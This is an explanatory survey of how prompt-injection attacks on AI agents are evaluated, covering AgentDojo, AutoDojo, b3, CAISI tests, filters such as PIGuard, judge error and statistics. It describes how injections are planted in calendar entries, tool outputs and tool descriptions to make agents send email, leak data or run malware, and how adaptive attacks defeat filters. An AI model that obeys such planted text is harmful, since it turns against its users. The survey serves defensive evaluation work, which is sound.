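An attacker can send a second email if the first one fails. If every attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

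1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because the attacker gets nothing only if all k fail. At 5% per attempt, ten attempts give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Someone who sends one email to each of a million agents cares about the 5%. Someone who wants a particular person's tax return cares about the 40%.

Attempts are often not independent. Suppose the 5% is an average over 100 tasks, of which five are always compromised and 95 never are. Ten attempts at each task still compromise only five of them. Whenever the chance of success varies between tasks, putting the average into the formula overstates how many tasks will be compromised. But an attacker can do better than the formula predicts by learning from each failure, or by sending a first email that leaves a note in the agent's memory to help the second succeed.

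*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) has data on how attacks overlap. Six fixed attacks on a model trained to resist injection had success rates of 23.5%, 7.4%, 5.6%, 4.1%, 1.7% and 1.6%. If the attacks had been independent, at least one would have worked on 38% of the examples. The measured figure was 28.9%, so the attacks tended to work on the same examples.

Two attacks with the same ASR can also pose different threats, because one may work on fewer tasks but more reliably. Hofer and colleagues compared two automated methods of writing injections for GPT-5. One tailored each injection to a known task, and the other looked for wording that would work on many tasks. Their ASRs were almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.7%, but within four attempts the tailored method compromised about 14% of the task pairs and the general method 30%. Dividing ASR by these shares gives the average success rate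 on the compromised pairs, about 32% for the tailored method and 16% for the general one.

The 30% figure also shows that "attempt" needs a definition. If each attempt were a single run with a 4.7% success rate, four attempts could compromise at most 18.8% of the pairs, even if no pair was compromised twice. An attempt here must therefore cover more than one run, and Hofer and colleagues did run each finished injection six times.

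Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a more serious mismatch in research on chatbot jailbreaks. A published comparison gave a new method 392 attempts per request and an older one a single attempt, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each, with no jailbreak, and got at least one prohibited answer for 83% of them. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had scored 88%, though with a slightly different judge. An evaluator who reports success over many attempts should also report the success rate from repeating the plain request.

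### How much a small test can show

Suppose an agent resists all 14 attacks in a test. Its measured ASR is 0%, but its true rate could be much higher. To find the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval, the evaluator looks for the rate at which 14 failures in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁴ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/14) ≈ 0.23

The test is therefore compatible with an agent that obeys almost one injection in four. Larger tests narrow the range slowly. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a 95% interval that reaches 1.9% for a run of 200 attempts without a success, using the approximate Wilson method. An evaluator needs about 370 attempts without a success to bring the exact upper limit down to 1%.

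In the invented test, 4 successes out of 100 give an exact 95% confidence interval of 1.1% to 9.9%. For the last conditional rate, 4 out of 10, the interval is much wider, from 12% to 74%. Late steps have this problem because few attacks reach them. An evaluator can collect as many attempts as needed to test permissions and execution by sending the attacker's calls straight to the harness, as if the model had obeyed every injection.

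Rerunning the same scenarios helps less than adding new ones. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) has 20 scenarios, so each accounts for five percentage points of the result. Running each one ten times would produce 200 runs but still cover only 20 situations, and a confidence interval that treated the runs as independent would be too narrow. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results, with replacement, and measures how much the rate varies between them. If scenarios are run more than once, the evaluator should sample whole scenarios, including all the runs of each one drawn.

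### Strict and relaxed success

A confidence interval covers the luck of the sample. It can't correct a bad decision about what to count.

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian et al., 2026) tests a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. The paper scores the same runs in two ways on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. Strict success requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the right arguments, such as the right account number. Relaxed success also counts attempts at the harmful action with wrong or missing arguments. If an agent sends the owner's money to a mistyped account, the attack doesn't count as a strict success, even though the owner has lost the money.

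| Model | Text, strict | Text, relaxed | Image, strict | Image, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 32.3% | 7.7% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.1% | 86.2% | 41.5% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 95.4% | 49.2% | 55.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

For GPT-5.4 mini, the defence reduces successful attacks by 74% under the strict definition and 62% under the relaxed one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models sometimes miscopy details from an image. If a model obeys the attacker but makes such a mistake, the result counts as a success for the defence under the strict definition. The percentages also depend on the number of attack templates tried, because a task pair counts as compromised if any of seven fixed templates works on it.

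With the default system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero. Zhang and colleagues read the records of the runs and found that the model often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete. They therefore added a prompt that told the agent it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification, and the table's figures for this model come from that setting. The original zero was partly due to hesitancy, which does protect users who keep the default prompt. But hesitancy may also stall the owner's own payments, and a developer who later tells the agent to stop asking questions will lose protection that the test result seemed to show.

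The ASR also depends on whether partial successes are counted. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), a model labelled 178 attacks as 65 successes, 27 partial successes and 86 failures. The ASR is 37% without the partial successes and 52% with them. When a different model relabelled the same attacks, the figures were 35% and 56%. Counting partial successes therefore changed the ASR much more than switching judges did.

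### Programmatic checks and model judges

A programmatic check is code that inspects what happened, such as whether the agent sent an email or changed a file. A model judge is a language model that reads the agent's output or a record of its actions and gives a verdict. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that four of the five prompt-injection benchmarks it examines rely mainly on programmatic yes-or-no checks. It argues that these checks are too coarse and that evaluators should examine the agent's whole course of action.

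Programmatic checks are inexpensive to run and give the same answer every time, but they can be consistently wrong. The crudest kind looks for a certain string in the model's answer. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, such a check flagged answers that mentioned the injected instruction, almost always to say that the model was disregarding it. Two attacks appeared to succeed 39% and 7% of the time, but the difference came from how often the model quoted them. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* avoids this problem by looking for the attacker's string only in the arguments of real tool calls. Checking the final state of the mailbox or bank account is even better, since a call may fail.

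Even a correct check can record an event that the benchmark itself caused. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful if the agent calls a tool that the attacker controls. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the benchmark added those tools to the agent's selection even if the agent had not chosen them. When they let the agent choose from the full list, ASR fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. They also found faults in AgentDojo's utility checks. One task asks the agent to send a summary to a colleague, and the check requires exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that sends the right summary and one extra message fails. In other tasks, the injection overwrites the bill the agent is supposed to pay, which makes the task impossible. After repairs, the undefended agent's utility under attack rose from 61% to 72%.

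Model judges can recognise a quotation or a partial success, but they introduce errors of their own. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect. If α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures it mistakes for successes, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

With a true rate of 4%, a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, the judge will report 8.6% on average. When attacks rarely succeed, most reported successes may be errors, because the judge has many more failures to misclassify. An evaluator who has measured both error rates on a sample labelled by people can solve the equation for α. The error rates have to come from the same agent and the same type of attack, because a judge may misclassify one model's style of refusal more often than another's.

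Hofer and colleagues compared a GPT-5-mini judge with AgentDojo's programmatic checks. The judge recognised every real success, but only 52.3% of the successes it reported against Qwen3-4B were real, and only 29.4% of those against GPT-5. Relying on it would have multiplied the ASR by about 1.9 for Qwen3-4B and 3.4 for GPT-5. Its accuracy was nevertheless higher on GPT-5 (86% against 53%), because most attacks on GPT-5 fail and the judge usually labelled those failures correctly. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a judge's quality when successes are rare. However, this judge's task was to guide the search for better attacks by scoring the agent's apparent intention after one response, which is closer to relaxed success than to strict success.

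Judges also differ. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) applied eight automated evaluators to identical chatbot responses. For the same 520 responses from Llama-3, one evaluator gave an ASR of 1.9% and another 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 5.0%. Those two evaluators also gave opposite results on whether Llama-2 or Llama-3 was more vulnerable. In one case, changing only the cutoff for a judge's scores lowered the ASR from 4.6%, counting scores of 3 or more out of 5, to 1.3%, counting only 5s. The paper tests for harmful text, and opinions differ more about that than about whether an email was sent. People who evaluate agents face the same difficulty when they ask a judge whether an action was "harmful" without defining the word.

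Judges can agree and still be wrong, since two models may make the same mistakes. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *ASPI* (2026), κ for attack success was 0.94 between model judges and 0.91 between models and people. Agreement among the human annotators, on a related scale, was only 0.78. Agreement also depends on the question. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 200 records of coding agents. The judges did well on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had used up resources, but struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions over a whole long log. Evaluators often want to know this about agents that run commands for an hour.

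Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise evaluators never to let the system under test grade itself. They prefer evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent says, such as file changes and network traffic records, and advise using an independent model as judge only where code can't determine the result. They also suggest that people check 10% to 20% of the automatic labels. Some evaluators combine methods, and the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a red-teaming competition, scored its attacks with two judges.

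Peng and colleagues used a string check to discard answers that showed no sign of the injection, then had two model judges each assess the rest three times. They counted an attack as successful only if all six verdicts were positive. This rule reduces false alarms, but it misses a real success if even one verdict is negative. They checked 300 labels by hand, including 267 negatives, and agreed with every one. The exact confidence interval for the negatives still includes an error rate of up to about 1.4%, which is as large as the 1.3% attack success rate they report for their own model against fixed attacks.

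## Experiments on input filters and model inference

To measure one stage of an agent, an evaluator removes the other stages or holds them fixed. The evaluator can test an input filter without an agent by collecting text that an agent's tools would return, planting injections in some of it, and counting what the filter flags. To test model inference, the evaluator writes the complete context for one call, including an attack, and scores the model's reply. Both tests take little enough compute to repeat thousands of times, and a failure can only come from the component under test.

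### Filters tested on tool outputs

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen input filters without an agent. Each filter is a small model that reads a tool's output before the output enters the agent's context and scores how much it resembles an injection. Liu used AgentDojo and τ-bench because both benchmarks include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu first ran those calls with no language model and no attack, so the outputs were certain to be harmless and every flag was a false alarm. Liu then planted published attack texts, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version.

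The table shows false alarms and blocked tasks at each filter's default threshold. To compare detection, Liu reset the thresholds so that each filter flagged 1% of the harmless text in the same test. A third benchmark, BIPIA, uses emails, tables and code answers instead of tool outputs.

| Filter | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | BIPIA attacks caught | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught |
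|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen filters on BIPIA but close to the worst on AgentDojo. Its false alarms included a one-line confirmation that a password had been updated. Liu counts a task as blocked if the filter flags any of the task's tool outputs, so a false-alarm rate of 29.5% per output results in 59.8% of tasks being blocked.

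PIGuard's published training data explains much of this. It contains 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, but none of the attacks that Liu used for the comparison. It also contains 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, without a tool output around them. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that contained one of these 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs that contained one of the other nine. Nine is a small sample, but there is no sign that training on the attack texts helped. Horizon-Labs's training data included none of the attacks. Its developers trained it on tool responses and documents with planted instructions, and it led on both agent benchmarks.

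A developer choosing a filter should therefore test it on the agent's own tool outputs. Measuring false alarms on harmless outputs is easy, and the results are more likely to hold elsewhere than detection results. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.67 between the false-alarm rankings on AgentDojo and τ-bench, but only 0.28 between the detection rankings.

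*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) found a similar mismatch when agents encountered injections in files, settings and terminal output while working. On a set of attacks chosen because they often succeeded, filters designed for chat reduced ASR only from 58.2% to about 44%. Adding security instructions to the agent's prompt reduced it to 14.3%, though the loss of utility varied between models.

### Filters against attacks that adapt

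Every attack in Liu's tests was static, so the detection rates are upper bounds. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) measured how much protection remains when the attacker can revise the injection. The study applied ten defences to working agents and used a separate language model to write new injections for each combination of agent and defence. The model had six rounds per target and received only the success rate of its earlier attempts, with no information about which defence was in place. For comparison, the study also ran a fixed injection template from AgentDojo.

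On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the static attack succeeded in less than 10% of cases even without a defence. PIGuard reduced that to 0.0%, but clean utility (utility with no attack present) fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, or from 51 to 31 of the 57 tasks. The generated attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases with PIGuard running, more often than the static attack did with no filter. Someone who had run only the static test would have thought that PIGuard gave complete protection in return for the lost utility.

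The five models in the main experiment show the same pattern at different levels.

| Model | Static, no filter | Static, PIGuard | Generated, no filter | Generated, PIGuard | Clean utility, no filter | Clean utility, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 0.0% | 52.4% | 28.0% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.9% | 0.0% | 8.7% | 5.1% | 77.2% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 0.0% | 34.7% | 4.6% | 63.2% | 33.3% |
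| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 10.5% | 89.5% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 70.2% | 47.4% |

PIGuard reduced successful generated attacks by about half on GPT-4o-mini and by 87% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An injection has to get past the filter and then influence the model, and wording that helps with one may hinder the other. Ma and colleagues found some evidence of this when they gave the attacking model more information, including PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure. ASR on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the new injections passed the filter more easily but were worse at directing the agent. A filter may therefore give some protection even against injections it doesn't catch, by pushing attackers towards weaker wording. We can learn very little about PIGuard from the Claude Haiku 4.5 results, because almost no attacks worked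 on that model anyway.

The generated attacks do worse than the static one in several rows. Ma and colleagues required every generated injection to be new, whereas a real attacker could reuse the old template wherever it works. The higher of the two figures is therefore the better estimate of actual risk. They ran the evaluation once and give no confidence intervals, so differences of a point or two mean little.

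*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using adaptive attacks by both automated methods and humans. The attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. The tests used each defence's own evaluation setup, so the results don't show which of the 12 is best.

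The attackers in that study had large amounts of computing power and detailed knowledge of the defence. Their results show whether anyone can break a defence, while AutoDojo's are closer to what an outsider with few resources can achieve. Both matter to a company, which may face a few well-resourced attacks on a valuable account and many more simple ones. Even a low ASR against adaptive attacks shows only that the attacks tested rarely succeeded.

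In AutoDojo, CaMeL was more robust than text screening. CaMeL checks where each argument of a tool call came from, and it kept the success rate of generated attacks at or below 1.8% on all five models. However, it also reduced clean utility on GPT-4o-mini from 66.7% to 26.3%.

### Tasks that leave decisions to outside text

Ma and colleagues also sorted the users' tasks by how much each request leaves unspecified. A fully specified request includes the action and every detail, such as a change of address with the new address given. A request to pay the bill in a certain file specifies the action, but the agent must get the amount and the recipient from the file. For the least specified requests, such as one to do everything on a to-do list, the agent must get even the action from outside text.

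For GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the static attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the task was fully specified, 63.9% when details were missing, and 87.5% when the action itself was missing. PIGuard reduced all three rates to zero. With PIGuard in place, the generated attacks succeeded in 17.3%, 31.1% and 54.2% of cases, respectively.

PIGuard detects text that resembles an instruction. When the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document, an injection can resemble the document's ordinary content, and a filter that blocked such content would also block the task. The assistant on the laptop has this problem if its owner writes "deal with my email" instead of asking for a summary.

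The size of the effect is uncertain. Only four of the 57 tasks leave the action open, and the 54.2% represents 13 successes in 24 cases. The travel tasks include no open-action tasks and the Slack tasks include no fully specified ones, so the overall comparison is partly between different applications. The banking tasks cover all three kinds and show the same order. Generated attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 13.9% of the fully specified banking cases, 23.2% of those with missing details and 66.7% of those with an open action, though the last figure comes from a single task.

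Ma and colleagues repeated the analysis on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with three groups of tasks. Two groups fitted the pattern, with compromise rates of up to 77.8% for open actions and at most 25.4% for fully specified tasks. In the third group, which covers everyday errands, GPT-4o-mini with no defence was compromised more than 66% of the time, however precise the request was. Ma and colleagues suspect that the agent took similar steps for every errand and so encountered similar injections. If they are right, the effect in the other groups may arise partly because a vague request makes the agent read more outside text.

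### One model call at a time

AutoDojo's rates depend on the filter, the model and the simulated tools together. To compare models alone, *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) introduces b3, a benchmark built from "threat snapshots". Each snapshot records an agent's state just before one call to its backbone model. It consists of the full context for that call, a rule for where to insert the attack, and a rule for scoring the model's output between 0 and 1.

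In one snapshot, a lawyer has asked a legal assistant to find precedents, and the assistant has retrieved a court filing that contains an attack. The attacker wants the assistant to email protected information about a witness to an outside address. The benchmark scores the model's tool call by how closely its recipient and text match what the attacker wanted, without sending the email.

The method depends on language models being stateless. A model m turns a context C into an output m(C), and nothing from earlier calls affects the result unless it is in C. Some providers store earlier text to save time, but resending it all would not change the model's behaviour. An evaluator can therefore start from C without running the steps that led to it. Inserting an attack a gives a poisoned context Cₐ, and the benchmark scores the output m(Cₐ). It repeats each call five times because models sample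 their outputs.

This justifies testing the call by itself, but it does not show that a real agent would reach that context. Every model gets the same frozen history, but in a real run each would write its own earlier steps, and a cautious model might never open the court filing. Bazinska and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a snapshot can't show how likely an agent is to retrieve the poisoned document.

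Attacks that need several calls are modeled as a chain of snapshots. Bazinska and colleagues suggest using the lowest score in the chain as a lower bound on overall risk, since the attacker may have other routes. But for the route they model, that score is closer to an upper bound, because the success rates of successive steps multiply.

To collect attacks, the researchers turned ten snapshots into an online game with 947 players. Each player faced one of seven backbone models, chosen at random, and received a score after every attempt. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 scored high enough to move up a level. The researchers sent these successful attacks to all seven models and kept the 210 with the highest average scores. These 210 attacks averaged 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the weaker set they released publicly.

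Each snapshot has three versions: one with a basic system prompt, one with a stronger prompt and usually more harmless text, and one in which the backbone model also judges its own output. The 30 versions, with 21 attacks each and five repetitions, require 3,150 scored outputs per model. The vulnerability score is the average of all of them:

V(m) = (1 / 3,150) Σ s

where s is the score of one output. It isn't an ASR, because partial success counts. A score of 0.34 could mean that 34% of attacks succeeded completely or that every attack obtained about a third of what the attacker wanted.

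Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models, all from 2025 or earlier. They ran some both with and without reasoning, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Reasoning lowered the vulnerability score of most of these models, which contradicts the conclusion of an earlier public competition. The exceptions were two of the smallest models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, which became more vulnerable.

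Model size made little difference. Without reasoning, larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family and sometimes did worse. With reasoning, larger models did modestly better, and most of the improvement was between the smallest models and the next size up. In the GPT-5 family, for example, the score fell from 0.38 for nano to 0.31 for mini and 0.28 for the full model. The open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.45 and 0.44, although the second is about six times larger.

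Closed models generally did better than open-weight models, although the best open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 0.34 and beat GPT-5.1 without reasoning. This does not show that closed weights are safer in themselves, because the test included the extra safeguards that companies often put around closed models but ran the open models without any.

The attacks in b3 are better than most fixed sets because players adapted them to each situation. But they adapted them to only seven models, and the benchmark uses the same 210 attacks on all 34, so it is a static test for the other 27. The paper reports two checks for whether this biased the ranking. Leaving out each attack when testing the model it came from made no difference, and the seven original models did not score noticeably worse than the rest. Neither check shows how a model would do against players who had practised on it.

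The ranking also depends on the type of attack. In four of the ten snapshots a user types the attack directly, and in six it is hidden in outside content such as a web page or a tool description. Bazinska and colleagues found that the best and worst models changed when they separated attacks by how they arrived and whether they targeted the model's message or its tool calls. The developer of a personal assistant would learn more from the results for hidden attacks than from the overall ranking.

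### The same attack in two places

In b3, the wording of the attack changes along with the place where it enters. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque et al., 2026) changes only the place. It puts identical text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, which the model reads when choosing a tool. The experiment covers 13 models on AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and workspace suites, which makes 52 combinations of model and suite.

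The average ASR was 37.5% for attacks in tool outputs and 31.5% for attacks in tool descriptions, but individual models had much larger gaps, in opposite directions. Gemini 3 Flash had an ASR of 8.8% for outputs and 74.6% for descriptions, while GPT-4.1 had 54.9% for outputs and 6.8% for descriptions. GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in tool outputs in all four suites but followed 18% to 41% of those in descriptions.

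The ranking of the models changed between the two surfaces, with 35 of the 78 possible pairs (44.9%) reversing order. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, and the paper's 95% confidence intervals include 50%. A developer who used a test of tool outputs to choose the safer of two models could therefore have chosen the one more vulnerable to an attack through a malicious plugin.

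For most models, testing only tool outputs did not greatly understate the risk. The higher of a model's two rates exceeded its rate for tool outputs by 9.1 percentage points on average, but the median was 1.4 points, and without Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 the average fell to 2.1. A developer can find out with fairly little testing whether a model is one of the exceptions. Sakib and colleagues used three task suites to predict which surface would be riskier in the fourth and were right 76.9% of the time. Trying five task pairs on both surfaces worked about as well.

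The experiment used one main style of attack text, which may work better in tool descriptions than in tool outputs, or the reverse. A tool's description is also in the context before the model chooses a tool, while its output appears only if the agent calls it. The results therefore combine how readily a model follows text in each place with how often that text reaches the model. In a small replication with four invented scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 behaved as before, but Llama 3.3 70B went from being more vulnerable through tool outputs to being more vulnerable through descriptions.

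Defences can reduce attacks through tool outputs without reducing attacks through tool descriptions. On the banking tasks, three undefended models had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 18.1% through outputs and 51.1% through descriptions. Repeating the user's request after each tool result lowered the ASR through outputs to 10.4%, but the ASR through descriptions was 54.6%. Withholding tools the task doesn't seem to need reduced both rates to zero, but utility fell from 64.6% to 27.1%. The filters in AutoDojo, including PIGuard, screened only what tools returned, so they would not have screened an attack in a description.

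### Permissions, later steps and real effects

The legal assistant in b3 isn't connected to a mail server. If the model fills in the attacker's address and the witness's details, the attack gets full marks, even if a real harness would have blocked the email or asked the lawyer to confirm it. Testing a frozen model call can show whether the model refused, but it can't distinguish a leak from an attempt that the agent's permissions would have stopped. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) points out that this difference matters for designing defences.

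A frozen call also ends after one reply, so it cannot reveal two patterns that Nguyen and colleagues found by letting 19 models work through long tasks from start to finish. First, most attacks failed without an explicit refusal, because the agent either never reached the planted text or read it and carried on. An average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded, and no model explicitly refused more than 1% of them. Second, models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to have higher attack success rates (a correlation of about 0.5), although for any one model the longer tasks were no riskier.

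AutoDojo and the two-surface study come closer to measuring real effects because AgentDojo's simulated bank and mailbox change when the agent acts. But the simulated bank has no fraud checks, so a payment that counts as a success in the benchmark might fail in reality. The agent's tools also don't run on an operating system, so the benchmark can miss damage that an agent could do with access to a real shell.

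## Experiments on tool calls and external resources

Evaluators have to run an agent to find out whether an email or a web page can make it misuse its tools. Doing this hundreds of times with a real bank account would be risky, so most researchers use simulated tools, and many use the same test bed, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *AgentDojo* contains four simulated workplaces, each with its own tools, ordinary user tasks and attacker's goals.

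| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (hotels, flights, restaurants) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same workplace. The first version had 629 pairs, and version 1.2.1, which Peng and colleagues used, has 949. Eight more goals in Workspace, each paired with its 40 user tasks, would account for the extra 320 pairs and raise Workspace's share of the benchmark from 38% to 59%. In the two-surface study by Sakib and colleagues, attacks in tool outputs had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 10.2% in Workspace and 58.2% in Slack. A model's overall ASR could therefore be lower in version 1.2.1 than in the first version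 even if the model stayed the same.

### One pair from request to score

In a Workspace pair that Hofer and colleagues describe, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event, and the attacker wants the agent to email a harmless greeting to an outside address. AgentDojo loads an invented inbox, calendar and cloud drive, and puts the attack text into the calendar entry for the event. The agent receives the question and descriptions of its tools, then looks up the event. The simulated calendar returns the entry with the attack text in it. If the model then requests the email tool, AgentDojo carries out the call by adding a sent message to the simulated mailbox.

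When the agent stops, two pieces of code score the run. The security check compares the workplace before and after the run and looks for the attacker's email. For some goals, security checks also use the record of tool calls. The utility check looks for the correct guests in the agent's answer. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a model judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

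The benchmark also stores the tool calls that each user task requires, so researchers can put the attack where the agent will look. *GRAD*, a 2026 paper on a defence for agents, confirmed that the attack text reached the agent in all 70 of its attack runs. Researchers can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to check that it can do the task.

### Scores from 2024 and 2026

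In 2024, more capable models were often easier to hijack. According to the original results, which *CorrGRPO* (2026) reprints, GPT-4o completed 69% of the user tasks without an attack and had an ASR of 47.7%. Command-R+ completed only 25% and had an ASR of 1%. Weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when they tried. But Claude 3 Opus completed 67% of the tasks with an ASR of 11.3%, so capability didn't settle the matter even then. (The AgentDojo paper's introduction puts the ASR against the best agents below 25%, about half of what its own results show for GPT-4o.)

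GPT-4o's ASR also depended heavily on the details of the attack. It was 92% in Slack, where the attacker controls much of what the tools return, and 0% for a Travel goal that required two unrelated actions. When the attack addressed the user by the wrong name, the ASR fell from 45.8% to 23.2%. One defence had the model choose its tools before it read any outside text, which reduced the ASR to 7.5%. This defence can't help when the tools for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack, as they are in 17% of the pairs of user task and attack.

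Some 2026 models resist static attacks much better and also complete more of the user's tasks. In *GRAD* (2026), DeepSeek Flash completed 34 of 35 tasks when not under attack, and one of 70 attacks on it succeeded, although with so few runs the exact 95% confidence interval for the ASR extends to 7.7%. GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks that Sakib and colleagues placed in tool outputs. Progress is uneven. Peng and colleagues measured an ASR of 26.7% for the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B, which completed 92.8% of the tasks, and *Kairos* (2026) reports 47.0% for the older GPT-4.1.

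Even for one model, the ASR varies between studies. GPT-4.1's average over the four workplaces was 47.0% in *Kairos* and 54.9% for the tool outputs tested by Sakib and colleagues. In Workspace alone, it was 35.0% in *Kairos* and 17.1% in the other study. The static attack in AutoDojo succeeded 22.6% of the time on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, compared with one success in 70 (1.4%) in *GRAD*, though the model's version and settings may have differed. It is therefore better to compare models within a single study.

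### New attacks in the US government's tests

AgentDojo's standard attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US, reports experiments on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which had been among the models most resistant to the standard attacks. CAISI staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using some of the Workspace tasks, then tested them on Workspace tasks they had set aside. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker would not have needed to know much about the agent's environment.

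In a separate test with five attacker goals, CAISI raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 57% to 80% by attempting each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always produce at least one success. The remaining 20% suggests that the agent consistently resisted some goals.

The average also combines very different kinds of damage. One of the five goals was to send an innocuous email, and another was to download and run a malicious program, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer. The agent ran the program in a large share of attempts. It seldom managed to steal the user's files and demand a ransom, but a company might still worry more about that goal than about the email. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each goal's success rate as well as the average.

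Much newer models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 81% figure doesn't measure how often new attacks would succeed on a current assistant.

### Automated attacks on open and closed models

CAISI relied on people to write its new attacks. A June 2026 paper by Hofer and colleagues compared two ways to automate this work, using 80 AgentDojo pairs. GCG uses a model's gradients to find text that makes the attacker's preferred reply more likely, so it needs access to the model's weights. TAP has another language model write an attack and revise it based on the agent's response, which requires only the ability to send text to the agent and see the results.

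TAP did better than GCG despite having less access to the model. In searches for attacks that work across many tasks, TAP had an ASR of 45.2% on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, compared with 24.1% for GCG. On GPT-5, a closed model, TAP's ASR was 4.7%. GCG could not run on GPT-5 directly, and the attacks it had found on open-weight models succeeded there less than 1% of the time.

This result alone doesn't show that closed models are safer, because GPT-5 is also much more capable than Qwen3-4B and a different company trained it. A second experiment separates some of these factors. Hofer and colleagues took GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models.

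| Model | ASR of general attacks from Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% |

Within the Qwen family, larger models were somewhat more resistant, but even the largest did much worse than the closed models. Closed weights may not be the cause, because attacks found on one Qwen model are more likely to work on other Qwen models. A fairer test would include a large open-weight model from another family, or attacks written separately for each target.

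Access to the weights may also help an attacker less than expected. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient with random choices, the ASR on Qwen3-4B in Slack and Workspace was about 33%, compared with about 25% with the gradient. The gradient might be more useful with a larger computing budget.

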